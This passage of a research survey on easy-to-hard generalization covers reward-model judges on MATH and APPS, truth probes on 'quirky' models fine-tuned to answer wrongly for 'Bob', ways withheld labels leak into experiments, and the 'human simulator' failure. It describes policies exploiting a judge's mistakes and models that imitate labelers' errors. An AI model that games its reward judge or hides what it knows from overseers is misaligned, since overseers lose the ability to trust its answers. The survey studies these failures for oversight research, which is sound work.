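Of the 26 additional problems that the best models solved, 23 were easy and 3 were hard. The hard-tier gain was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than that, but chance could still easily produce a difference of three problems. With PRM800K, PPO with the judge raised the total from 99 to 147 problems, but again few of the additional problems (7 of 48) were hard.

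The headline result therefore mainly shows that reinforcement learning improved the model on the levels for which it had labels. It shows little transfer to the hard tier, where accuracy stayed close to its starting point.

The table also doesn't show that the hard questions were useful in training. The better of the two PPO runs used both the judge and the hard questions, while the other used neither, so the difference of two hard problems could come from either change. DPO matched the better run's score with the judge but no hard questions, and when it included them, the number of hard problems solved fell from 42 to 28. The rule described for building DPO pairs keeps only pairs of solutions whose scores differ by more than 1. A judge's score between 0 and 1 can't produce such a difference by itself, so pairs for the unanswered questions must have followed some other rule.

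Hard labels weren't much help either. Ordinary fine-tuning on MetaMath solved 39 hard problems after training on easy solutions, 40 after training on hard ones, and 36 after training on both. (For training on both, the scores on the two tiers imply 31.8% overall, but the table lists 31.4%.) In the last two rows of the table above, adding the hard answers raised the number of hard problems solved from 28 to 32, still well below the 42 that DPO reached without them. With PRM800K, PPO on hard problems and their answers solved 24 hard problems, compared with 37 for PPO on easy ones. This may be partly because a model that rarely solves hard problems gets few rewards when its answers are checked. Because hard labels added so little, the experiment can't show that a judge makes up for not having them.

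The judge helped clearly in voting but hardly at all in reinforcement learning. In voting, the judge chooses from hundreds of solutions that the model can already write. Reinforcement learning has to change the model so that its single answer is more often correct, and the model may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) found that incorrect solutions that a process reward model scored highly were generally longer, in both words and steps, than incorrect solutions with low scores. Checking the final answer can catch these high-scoring incorrect solutions when the correct answer is known, but otherwise training rewards them. Picking the highest-scoring solution carries the same risk, which Sun and colleagues suggest as a reason why this method worked less well than weighted voting.

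A newer experiment separates the effect of the judge from the effect of the extra problems more cleanly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains a model with rewards from a language model that reasons before judging. Training on problems with hard-to-verify answers, without reference answers, gave a score of 43.4. Training on easy-to-verify problems gave 39.6 with an answer check and 41.2 with the judge, so more than half of the advantage came from including the hard-to-verify problems. "Hard to verify" refers to the form of the answer, such as a complicated mathematical expression, not to the problem's difficulty. The result still shows that training on target problems without an answer key can help when the judge is good enough.

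### Programming problems

Sun and colleagues repeated the selection experiment on APPS, a set of programming problems graded introductory, interview or competition. They trained outcome reward models on introductory problems only and used them to choose the best of 16 programs. The table gives the share of problems solved by a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

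| | Introductory (100) | Interview (300) | Competition (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 19.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Judge's choice from 16 | 30.0% | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| At least one of 16 correct | 44.0% | 18.3% | 8.0% |

A random choice would reach the top row on average, and a perfect judge would reach the bottom row. On the introductory problems, the judge gained 11 of the 25 points between random and perfect choice (44%). On the interview problems, it gained 5.4 of 13 points (42%). By this measure, the judge was about as effective one grade above its training problems as on the grade it was trained for. This is better evidence of transfer than the reinforcement-learning result, because it compares the judge's performance on each tier with what was achievable there.

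The competition grade is too small to show whether the finding holds there. The judge's choice solved 3 of 100 problems, where a random choice would have solved about 2, which is 17% of the possible improvement. One more solved problem would raise that to 33%, and one fewer would lower it to zero. The smaller 7-billion-parameter model also went from solving 0 competition problems to solving 3.

### Judges on olympiad problems

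The benchmark from Zheng and colleagues tests judges directly, without a solver in between. It has 3,400 solutions to problems from four datasets, which range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) through MATH to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution correct if it had none, and a judge has to do the same.

The score is an F1, here the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A judge that approves nearly everything might be 90% accurate on correct solutions but 20% accurate on flawed ones, and would score only 33%. The table also includes one later model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025).

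| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted only | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted only | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The second row is the closest to an easy-to-hard experiment. PRM800K has human step labels on MATH problems of all levels, so the olympiad collections act as a harder tier. The score of the judge trained on PRM800K falls by 18 points between MATH and Omni-MATH but remains far above that of Skywork-PRM-7B. The prompted QwQ model, which had no such training, loses 17 points over the same range, so much of the fall may come from the solutions being harder to judge rather than from training on easier ones. There is no judge trained on olympiad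 labels, so we can't separate the two causes.

Poor calibration may explain part of Skywork's collapse. Its reward model gives each step a score, and Zheng and colleagues counted a step as correct if its score was above the threshold that worked best on GSM8K. If typical scores shift on harder problems, that threshold will misclassify many steps even where the model still ranks good steps above bad ones. Weighted voting doesn't need a threshold, so a reward model that does poorly on this test could still be useful for it.

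*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that a small judge trained only on MATH beats Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model on both olympiad sets, and describes this as strong generalization from easier to harder problems. The Skywork model is a weak baseline, scoring about 19 on each set.

The benchmark also shows a problem with learning from final answers. Among solutions with a correct final answer, experts found a mistaken step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Correct answers to easy problems nearly always come from correct reasoning, so an outcome reward model trained on those problems can learn to recognize either one. On olympiad problems, correct answers often come from flawed reasoning, so a judge that correctly rejects a flawed argument may lose points if the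 experimenters score it by final answers.

Since then, the baseline that an easy-trained judge has to beat has risen. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), R1-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, scored 77.7 on the OlympiadBench part and 76.6 on the Omni-MATH part when asked for the first bad step. Such models have probably learned from many hard problems with known answers, so their scores aren't evidence of easy-to-hard generalization, but a developer can get these scores without training a judge. Scores also depend on the prompt. QwQ-32B scored 65.4 on OlympiadBench when asked for the first bad step, but 40.1 when asked for a verdict on every step, so anyone using a prompted judge as a baseline should try several prompts first.

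### Truth probes when the model gives wrong answers

The solvers in these experiments often make mistakes, but nobody trained them to mislead. Mallen and colleagues tested judges in a harsher setting, where the model's own answers on the hard tier are systematically wrong. They fine-tuned each of eight language models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) separately on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, the model accepts a sum for Bob if its first digit is one too high, so it would call 24 + 31 = 65 true.

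Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on Alice's prompts from the easiest 25% of each dataset and tested them on Bob's prompts from the hardest 25%. They measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number in addition, the city's population in geography questions, and the average loss of a family of language models in three text datasets. The questions in one dataset are about whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants. Its easiest quarter contains the largest cities, so the answer there is always yes. A probe can't learn to separate true from false on those examples, so they left this dataset out of the transfer results.

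The experiment is difficult mainly because the training data is ambiguous. On Alice's easy questions, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe can fit the labels perfectly by detecting either one. The two answers differ in Bob's prompts, where a probe that has learned to predict the model's answer instead of the correct one repeats Bob's mistakes.

The best of the seven probe types used *contrast pairs*, which are made by recording the activations for a question with one answer added and then with the opposite answer. This probe had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. Mallen and colleagues report that it recovered 75% of the gap between them.

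Two comparisons help explain the quarter that the probe did not recover. A probe trained and tested on questions of all difficulties, so that only the name changed from Alice to Bob, recovered 89%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the step from easy to hard questions. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's own prompts recovered 98%, so the models' activations contained nearly all of the relevant information even when the output was wrong, and the probe trained on easy questions missed some of it.

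Recovery varied widely across datasets, even without the unreliable ratios for "capitals" and "authors". The same probe recovered 92% on the sentiment of product reviews and on whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on school science questions. School science is closest to the subjects in which experts are scarce, so the 75% average should be treated with caution.

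Adding hard questions to the training data made two of the probe types worse. The share of the gap they recovered fell from 54% to 15% for one and from 54% to 36% for the other. These probes need almost no labels, because they look for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation are opposites. Training only on easy questions had apparently kept them from finding some other pattern.

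Prompt format also affected the results. For one model, Mistral 7B, replacing the single question template with a mixture of styles lowered the average across probes from 63% to 41%. Ending every prompt by asking whether the statement is factually correct brought the average back up to 61%. Real requests to a model vary at least as much as the prompts in the mixture.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when the model has stopped being truthful, without using labeled examples of untruthful behavior. They recorded how the probes' outputs at all layers normally vary on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new question deviates from that pattern. With the best probes, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Both sets need to be hard because otherwise the detector might just be reacting to difficulty. In practice, someone would still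 have to decide how large a deviation should raise an alarm, with only easy questions to calibrate on.

The experiment supplements the work on reward models with a test in which trusting the model's output fails by design. But the mistakes are artificial, since they follow a simple rule the model learned through fine-tuning shortly before the test. Mallen and colleagues warn that models with naturally acquired errors may not keep a separate representation of the truth in the same way.

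### Probes since then

Later work supports the idea that very simple statements can teach a probe something general. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on basic factual statements and tested them on the exam benchmark MMLU, using Llama 3.1 8B. These probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU questions, which would usually be the ceiling. This may be because plain statements are better training material for a probe than exam questions, regardless of difficulty.

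*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports more mixed results. Its easy-trained probe learned only from statements that one number is larger than another, and was tested on whether a sequence of computer commands is malicious. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is high for a probe trained on such different data, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Mallen and colleagues also found that probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models. But the newer paper found no technique that was reliable across all its tests, some of which add distracting features to the data. It suggests that earlier evaluations, including those of easy-to-hard methods, may have been too optimistic.

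The choice of wrong answers for training may also matter. *Inside-Out* (2025) trains its probe only on questions the model answers correctly, which resembles training on an easy tier. It warns that wrong answers invented by experimenters will often be ones to which the model assigns low probability, so the probe may learn to detect likelihood instead of correctness. The paper didn't test this. If it happens, the probe would score well on easy questions, where the correct answer is usually also the likely one, and fail on hard questions where the model assigns a wrong answer higher probability.

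Newer methods go beyond linear probes. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky models as evidence that probes can recover correct answers when a model outputs wrong ones, but it trains the model itself to reveal such knowledge through a second persona. It also describes recent methods that train a separate decoder to interpret the activations. If these methods learn only from cases where the model's answer is correct, they could learn to report either the truth or the model's answer, as linear probes could.

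The choice of layer for a probe is especially important. Mallen and colleagues found that middle layers transferred best, while probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's output. They chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on its training distribution as at the best layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows how this rule can fail. Probes trained on its simplest facts were almost perfect on those facts from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated versions of the same facts was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The failure disappeared in the middle layers. The rule would pick layer 4 or earlier for these probes, and a researcher with labels only for the simple facts would see no sign of the problem.

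## How do the withheld labels get back into the experiment?

Even when the hard tier's labels are kept out of the training file, they can influence decisions about which solutions to train on, when to stop training and which layer to probe. They may also have influenced the model years earlier, if the problems and their answers were on the internet. Any such influence before scoring is label leakage. It usually makes easy labels look more useful than they would be in a real labeling gap, where there is no answer key.

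### What the method may use

Methods may use hard questions without their answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* allows its methods to use unlabeled examples of the target task, labeled examples of a much easier task, and a language model that has only been pretrained. During training, they may not use information about what proportion of the target examples are true, whether each example has an objective answer, or which distracting features the dataset contains.

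Some methods depend on the rule about proportions. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), one of the nearly label-free probes, suits training sets in which about half of the statements are true. A company that collects computer commands will get mostly harmless ones, and it can't balance the collection without knowing which ones are malicious. In the paper's tests with training sets in which 99% or 100% of the command sequences were harmless, only the easy-trained probe, which isn't trained on the target set, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75.

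When a benchmark's creators use the labels to make half its examples true, they give methods such as CCS information that a developer would lack. How much this information helps varies. Compared with training on a balanced set of solutions to GSM8K problems, CCS did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every one was right.

### Answers in the pretraining text

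Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had memorized test questions, and they describe finding such contamination in pretraining text as an unsolved problem. MATH is also at risk because it consists of contest problems with full written solutions, and because the Llemma models that Sun and colleagues used had extra training on mathematics.

Pretraining data leaks labels when it contains the answers to particular test questions, because nobody could have written down the answers to problems that nobody can solve. General knowledge doesn't count as leakage. A textbook chapter on quantum mechanics helps a model with college physics, but a developer who really had no labels would benefit from it just as much. Near-copies of test questions, such as a contest problem with new numbers, are harder to classify.

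Contamination can look like excellent generalization from easy to hard problems. Hase and colleagues found that Qwen-72B scored about 85% on the hard questions in StrategyQA whether its prompt contained easy or hard examples, while Llama-2-70b and Mixtral got no higher than about 67%. They suspect that Qwen had trained on StrategyQA data with written-out reasoning. Qwen's two scores differ by only 0.2 points, so its SGR is close to 100%.

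Whether memorized answers distort the SGR depends on when the model can recall them. Suppose a fifth of the hard questions are in the pretraining text, and the model answers those correctly whenever it recalls them.

| | Floor | Easy-trained | Ceiling | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing memorized | 50% | 52% | 60% | 20% |
| A fifth memorized, recalled with any prompt | 60% | 61.6% | 68% | 20% |
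| A fifth memorized, recalled only after examples | 50% | 61.6% | 68% | 64% |

If the model recalls the answers with any prompt, all three scores rise. The headroom shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the SGR stays the same. If the model recalls them only after seeing a few examples in the right format, the floor doesn't change and the SGR more than triples. The StrategyQA experiment could have been distorted in this second way, because the zero-shot model picked an answer directly, while the prompts with examples made it reason in writing.

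Hase and colleagues recommend test sets that are private or were collected after the model's training cutoff. New questions are scarce. The AIME adds only 30 problems a year, and an accuracy near 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of 9 points. Using older models, which also helps with headroom, makes more questions usable. A model from 2023 can't have memorized a question written in 2025, so several years of new contest problems are available for testing it. A researcher can also measure the floor with trivial examples in the right format, which would expose some memorized answers that might otherwise be attributed to the easy labels.

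### Training data that depends on hard answers

Sun and colleagues trained on worked solutions written by GPT-4 (PRM800K) and ChatGPT (MetaMath), and called these solutions simulated human demonstrations. The solutions that come with MATH skip many steps, which makes them hard for a language model to imitate. For PRM800K, a filter kept only the solutions with correct answers.

Filtering by correct answers is harmless as long as it applies only to levels 1 to 3, where the method may use the answers anyway. It would leak information from the withheld labels if a team filtered all five levels and then reused the remaining hard problems as "unlabeled" questions. The pool would then contain only problems that GPT-4 had solved at least once, and would leave out those most like the problems experts can't label. Sun and colleagues avoided this in reinforcement learning by drawing on all the MATH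 questions outside their test and validation sets.

Hard labels may also influence the experiment less directly, through the easy solutions. GPT-4, which wrote the level 2 solutions, also produced correct solutions at levels 4 and 5. If it learned to do so partly from hard problems with known answers, its level 2 solutions may contain habits that are useful at level 5, such as splitting a problem into cases. In a real labeling gap, no one who can solve the hard problems is available to write the easy solutions.

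The source of the solutions seems to matter. With the same three levels of MATH, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 12.2% of the hard tier after training on PRM800K solutions and 14.9% after training on MetaMath. That 2.7-point difference is larger than the gain from reinforcement learning on MetaMath. It shows that "trained only on easy labels" leaves out something important about the training data, but not that ChatGPT's knowledge of hard problems leaked, because MetaMath also includes GSM8K problems and can have several solutions per question.

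A cleaner alternative is to have the model write its own solutions to easy problems and keep only those that reach the right answer. ReST-EM, one of the reinforcement-learning methods in the same paper, does this by sampling 32 solutions per question and keeping at most 10. But it started from a model already trained on the GPT-4 or ChatGPT solutions, so removing the concern would require a different starting model.

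Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned their model to answer truthfully for Alice and describe no restriction to easy questions, so the model itself was trained on correct labels for hard ones. It wasn't trained on the answers to the test questions, which came from a separate part of the data. But training on labeled questions of the same difficulty may have given it a clearer internal representation of the truth on hard questions than an ordinary model would have.

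They did this on purpose, to imitate a model that knows more than its overseers. This is a reasonable way to study whether a probe can find knowledge that the model definitely has, but it is less realistic as a simulation of missing labels. Fine-tuning on correct answers to only the easiest quarter of the questions would show how much the probes depend on the model having been trained on the harder answers.

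Some leaks are harmless because the labels wouldn't have helped much even if they had been openly included in training. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of Sun and colleagues, hard answers added little. With PPO and only an answer check, the score on hard problems was lower when training included those answers. It was 10.7% with them and 14.1% without them on PRM800K, and 13.4% and 15.3% on MetaMath. If thousands of openly supplied hard answers don't raise the score, a few leaked into the same kind of training probably didn't either. This argument doesn't cover leaks through the choice of settings, where labels affect the result differently.

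### Settings tuned on the hard tier

Withheld labels can get back into an experiment when researchers use the hard-tier score to choose its settings. Hase and colleagues had to limit how much text Llama-2-70b could write before answering. They chose 100 tokens (word fragments) for StrategyQA and 300 for GSM8K, and report that they based these limits on performance on the hard test questions. They wanted the lowest limit that didn't reduce accuracy, because long answers from such a large model take a lot of compute.

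This probably changed the results very little. The limit wasn't chosen to maximize the score, and the same limit applied to easy-trained and hard-trained models. Tuning the limit on easy problems could also have worked badly, because a limit that fits solutions with two or three steps might cut off solutions with eleven.

The researcher can set the limit without labels by running the model on the hard questions and raising the limit until nearly all of its answers finish. This uses only the questions and the model's outputs, which would both be available in a real gap. The same approach works for other settings that concern the form of an answer, such as whether a program can find the final number in the text.

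Labels can also influence settings through earlier research. Hase and colleagues used prompt templates that had succeeded in previous work, and measuring that success required labels. They tuned the settings for their linear probes and fine-tuning on a smaller Llama model using ARC, then applied them to the other datasets. This is good practice for MMLU, GSM8K and StrategyQA, because their hard labels played no part in the tuning, but ARC's hard labels may have.

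Tuning can also make easy labels look less effective. For the StrategyQA floor, the same team considered a prompt that asks the model to think step by step, but scored the two answers directly because that worked better. Choosing the better of two floors lowers the SGR whenever the easy-trained model scores below the ceiling. Readers therefore need to know which of the three scores, if any, benefited from tuning.

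### Choosing when to stop training

Researchers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and report the best one. If they choose that checkpoint by its score on the hard test problems, the reported score will be too high even when all the checkpoints are equally good.

Suppose the hard tier has 250 problems and each checkpoint has a true accuracy of 15%. The standard error of a single score is

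√(0.15 × 0.85 / 250) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

Some checkpoints will score above 15% by luck and others below. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best checkpoint will appear to score about 18.5%, with the extra 3.5 points coming entirely from picking the highest score.

| Equal checkpoints to choose from | Average inflation |
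|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 5.7 points |

The figures are upper estimates for checkpoints from one training run, because those checkpoints get many of the same problems right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half as large (the factor is √(1 − 0.75)). For ten checkpoints, it is still about 1.7 points, more than the 1.1 points that reinforcement learning on MetaMath added to the score on the hard tier.

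Checkpoint selection can distort the SGR more than the accuracy. With a floor of 15%, an easy-trained score of 19% and a ceiling of 25%, the SGR is 40%. If only the easy-trained model gains the 3.5 points, the SGR rises to 75%. If the ceiling model gains them too, it rises to 56%. Selecting checkpoints the same way for both trained models therefore reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the zero-shot model has no checkpoints to choose from.

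The standard remedy is to choose the checkpoint on a separate validation set and report its score on the test set. Sun and colleagues set aside 500 problems for validation, sampled uniformly across all five levels, and used accuracy on them to decide when to stop each reinforcement-learning method. Luck on the validation problems doesn't carry over to the test problems, so their test scores don't have the inflation shown in the table.

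But a validation set of this kind still uses labels that wouldn't be available if the hard problems really lacked expert labels. Given the mix of levels in MATH, about 270 of the set's 500 problems would be at levels 4 and 5. The paper describes the selection without mentioning any restriction to the easy levels, so hard labels very probably influenced when training stopped.

Such labels are valuable if the checkpoints really differ. Let their true accuracies on the hard tier have a standard deviation of *t* points, and let each validation score have a standard error of *s* points. Choosing the best of ten then improves true accuracy by about

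1.54 × t² / √(t² + s²)

If *t* is 2 and *s* is 2.3, the gain is 2 points. The chosen model really is better, so the gain will show up on any test set, however clean. But a developer facing a real gap couldn't have obtained it, because they would have no way to tell which checkpoint was best on the hard problems.

The gain was probably smaller for Sun and colleagues, because they selected on accuracy across all levels. It could still explain some of the difference between their models before and after reinforcement learning, since they describe this selection only for reinforcement learning and list a fixed three epochs (passes through the data) for the fine-tuned models. Comparisons between two reinforcement-learning methods are safer because both used the same selection.

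A stricter experiment would choose the checkpoint by its score on new easy problems. The chess experiments suggest that training can keep improving a model on easy problems after it has started to make the model worse on hard ones. In that case, the checkpoint with the best easy score could be among the worst on the hard tier. A developer without hard labels would face this problem, so a realistic test should include it.

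A researcher could make a better-informed choice of checkpoint by first testing a stopping rule within the easy tier. In MATH, the researcher could train on levels 1 and 2, see how long accuracy on level 3 keeps rising, and use the same stopping rule when training on all three levels. The researcher could also, with almost no extra work, report two hard-tier scores, one for the checkpoint chosen on easy problems and one for the checkpoint chosen with hard labels. The difference between them estimates how much choosing with hard labels raised the score.

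### Layers and signs

A researcher faces a similar choice with truth probes, because they can train one on every layer of the model but have to choose one to report. Suppose that 32 layers contain no information about the truth and the test has 250 statements, half of them true. Each probe's AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.037, and the best of the 32 would reach about 0.58 by luck if the errors were independent. In a real model, some layers' probes also work better than others, so using hard-tier labels to choose the layer can raise the reported AUROC by much more than luck alone would.

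Mallen and colleagues choose the layer using only labels from the easy questions. They take the earliest layer whose AUROC on those questions is at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. For example, if the best layer reaches 0.90, they take the first layer at 0.88 or higher.

The preference for early layers is based partly on the paper's own finding that middle layers transfer best to Bob's prompts, which required correct labels for those prompts. Other researchers had seen similar patterns in other models, so the rule isn't simply fitted to this test. Still, withheld labels can shape a rule even if applying it never uses them. The best remedy is to settle on the rule in advance and test it on datasets that didn't influence its design.

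Nearly label-free probes also require a choice of sign. CCS, for example, finds a direction in the activations but doesn't determine which end of it means "true". One well-chosen label can settle this, and it can change the score greatly, because reversing a probe's sign turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, and one of 0.05 into 0.95.

Mallen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some probes with random weights reach a high AUROC just because someone used labels to choose their signs. They therefore include random probes as a baseline and choose their signs on Alice's easy questions. A high score for a label-free method means little unless it beats this baseline.

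The main experiment uses the easy questions to settle the sign for every method, except when the nearly label-free probes also learn from hard questions. In that run, Alice's labels are used as an oracle to settle the sign, which gives the probes an advantage they would not have in a real application. They still recovered less of the gap than the same probes trained on easy questions alone, so the leak strengthens the conclusion.

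The same reasoning applies to *Three Concrete Challenges*. It takes activations from the layer where CCS works best on the unmodified GSM8K problems, and picks the sign of each unsupervised probe to maximize AUROC. It also compares two choices of easy training data on a version of GSM8K and keeps the simpler one, because they perform about equally well. So labels from the target task helped set up the easy-trained probe in the GSM8K experiments. The paper's conclusion that none of the methods is reliable still stands, since they would hardly have done better with less help. Its high scores are harder to trust than its low ones, although the command-sequence results at least use a layer chosen on a different task.

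### Grading the problems

Labels can also leak before any training, when the researcher sorts the problems into tiers of difficulty. Loss and item response theory both need the correct answer to every problem, and so do some measures based on people. Examples are the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps, which Hase and colleagues count from worked solutions that people wrote.

On yes/no questions, a difficulty tier based on a reference model's loss can reveal the answers. Suppose the model gets 30% of the questions wrong. Its loss is highest where it gives the correct answer the lowest probability, so the hardest quarter by loss consists entirely of questions it gets wrong. Anyone who knows this can score 100% on the hard tier by reversing the model's answers.

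Mallen and colleagues graded the difficulty of questions in three of their datasets by the average loss of the Pythia models. Six of the eight models they probed were also from the Pythia family. Averaging over several models makes it less exact to infer a label from a question's difficulty tier, and their probes trained on easy questions had no access to the tier. A method that trains on the hard questions as a separate group, even without labels, could accidentally learn to make a similar inference.

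Grading difficulty by loss also puts mislabeled problems among the hardest ones. If a label is wrong and the reference models predict the right answer, their loss on that label will be high. If 5% of all labels are wrong, up to 20% of those in the hardest quarter could be wrong, which would lower the ceiling and reward models for matching the errors.

For ARC and GSM8K, which have enough questions, Hase and colleagues set aside 1,000 to train and check the models that grade the difficulty of the rest. They don't use those questions again in the experiment, but each remaining question's grade still depends on its own label. Difficulty measures that need only the question avoid this problem. Mallen and colleagues used several, such as the number of ratings a book has on Goodreads.

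### An audit of the routes

The sizes in this table are rough, and most come from the worked examples above rather than from measurements.

| Route | What leaks | Likely size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Answers to test questions | Unknown; raises an SGR of 20% to 64% in the example | Private questions, or questions newer than the model |
| Solutions by a stronger model | Skill learned from hard problems | Unknown; changing the source moved one hard-tier score by 2.7 points | The model's own solutions, filtered by easy answers |
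| Fine-tuning the model before probing it | Correct labels on similar hard questions | Unmeasured | Correct labels for easy questions only |
| Balanced unlabeled data | The share of true statements | From none to large, depending on the task | Natural proportions |
| Output limits and prompts | Hard-tier accuracy | Small if all models share them | Set them from unlabeled outputs or another dataset |
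| Checkpoint chosen on the test problems | Test labels | Up to 3.5 points for ten checkpoints and 250 problems | A separate validation set |
| Checkpoint chosen on other hard problems | Hard validation labels | None if checkpoints are equal; 2 points in the example | Easy validation problems |
| Layer of a probe | Hard-tier AUROC | 0.08 from luck alone in the example; more if layers differ | A rule fixed in advance that uses easy labels |
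| Sign of a probe | Which end means "true" | Can turn 0.3 into 0.7 | Easy labels, with random probes as a baseline |
| Difficulty grades | Which answers the reference models got wrong | Up to the full answer on yes/no questions | Grades that need only the question |

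## How can visible signs of difficulty distort the score?

Hard problems often look different from easy ones. They may be longer, use rarer words or belong to more advanced subjects. A model can detect these cues without seeing the withheld labels, and this can distort the hard-tier score in two ways. If a cue correlates with the correct answer, the model can score well by following the cue and ignoring the problem. The model may also use cues to recognize the kind of problem left unlabeled in training and treat it differently from the problems it was trained on.

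### Cues that predict the answer

Suppose a dataset consists of yes/no questions, sorted into tiers by length, and longer questions are more often "yes" in both tiers. A model trained on the easy tier learns to say "yes" to the longer questions and "no" to the shorter ones. Every hard question is long by the standards of the easy tier, so the model always answers "yes" there. If 70% of the hard tier is "yes", it scores 70%. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 75%, the SGR is

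(70 − 60) / (75 − 60) = 67%

The model achieves this respectable-looking result without solving a single problem. Comparing the result with the ceiling doesn't show this, because a model trained on hard labels can learn the same preference for "yes". That preference may account for most of the ceiling's 15-point advantage over the floor.

This model's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on "yes" questions (100%) and "no" questions (0%), would be 50%, which is chance level. Its AUROC would also be at chance, 0.5, since the model doesn't rank any question above another. But a model that becomes more confident of "yes" as questions get longer would still have an AUROC above 0.5 if longer questions in the hard tier are more likely to have the answer "yes".

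Cues can also lower the score. If Hase and colleagues had sorted StrategyQA by answer length, every "no" question would have counted as easier than every "yes" question. A model trained only on "no" answers might answer "no" to everything and get 0% on a hard tier of "yes" questions. A model trained on the hard tier could get 100% by always answering "yes". With a zero-shot accuracy of 60%, the SGR would be −150%, although neither model had learned trivia.

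The same team did sort the multiple-choice questions in ARC and MMLU by answer length, which creates a weaker version of the problem. The correct answers in the hard tier are all fairly long, so picking the longest option probably beats guessing there and probably does worse than guessing in the easy tier. A model trained on the easy tier could therefore learn the wrong preference for the hard tier. The SGRs on these splits were still high, so answer length can't have misled Llama-2-70b much.

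Mallen and colleagues grade cities as harder the fewer inhabitants they have. In their dataset about whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, which they had to leave out of their transfer results, this difficulty grade completely determines the answer. Their "capitals" dataset uses the same grade. Large cities are more likely than small ones to be regional capitals, so the grade predicts the answer there too, though less reliably. Experimenters can catch such cases before training by checking how well the difficulty grade alone predicts the label.

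Other cues come from the habits of the people who wrote the questions. One of the quirky datasets asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Gururangan and colleagues had earlier found word patterns in such data that hint at the answer. Mallen and colleagues used one of these patterns as the rule for Bob's mistakes, so his answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation, such as "not" or "nobody". For product reviews, his answer depends on whether the review contains any of about 2,000 positive words.

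These crude rules are right fairly often. The probes trained on Bob's answers, which provide the floor for PGR, had an AUROC of 0.65 for the sentence pairs and 0.69 for the reviews. Following the same word rules therefore adds little to an easy-trained probe's PGR. SGR doesn't correct for these rules in the same way, because its floor is a zero-shot model that may not use the cue.

### True answers and labelers' answers

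Researchers train a model on labels for easy problems because they want it to give correct answers. But the labels also fit the rule of giving whatever answer a human labeler would give. Labelers are right about the easy problems, so the two rules agree on every training example and differ only on problems that labelers get wrong. Burns and colleagues call the second rule the "human simulator" failure. The idea comes from a theoretical report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when people can't check it.

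In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins with probability 2/3, but many people say 1/2. Suppose a model has been trained only on simple problems about coins and dice, which people label correctly. Its answer to the Monty Hall problem will be 2/3 if it has learned to give true answers, or 1/2 if it has learned to answer as people do.

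More coin and dice problems wouldn't help, because both rules predict their labels equally well. In terms of probabilities,

P(truth | easy labels) / P(imitation | easy labels) = P(truth) / P(imitation)

The labels rule out many other ways of answering, but they fit these two rules equally well. Which one the model learns depends on which is easier to learn in training.

A model that imitates people has to predict where they go wrong. Signs of difficulty help it do this, because a question that looks hard for people is more likely to have a popular wrong answer. A model could also follow a simpler mixed rule, giving true answers to questions that look like the labeled ones and doing something else when a question looks harder. The easy labels also fit this rule perfectly.

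Weak-to-strong experiments put the labeler's mistakes into the training data. Burns and colleagues describe these mistakes as "instance-dependent", meaning that they depend on the example instead of occurring at random, and describe hard examples as the ones that a weak supervisor can't label reliably. If most of the mistakes are on hard examples, the large model can learn to be correct on easy problems and wrong in a typical way on hard ones.

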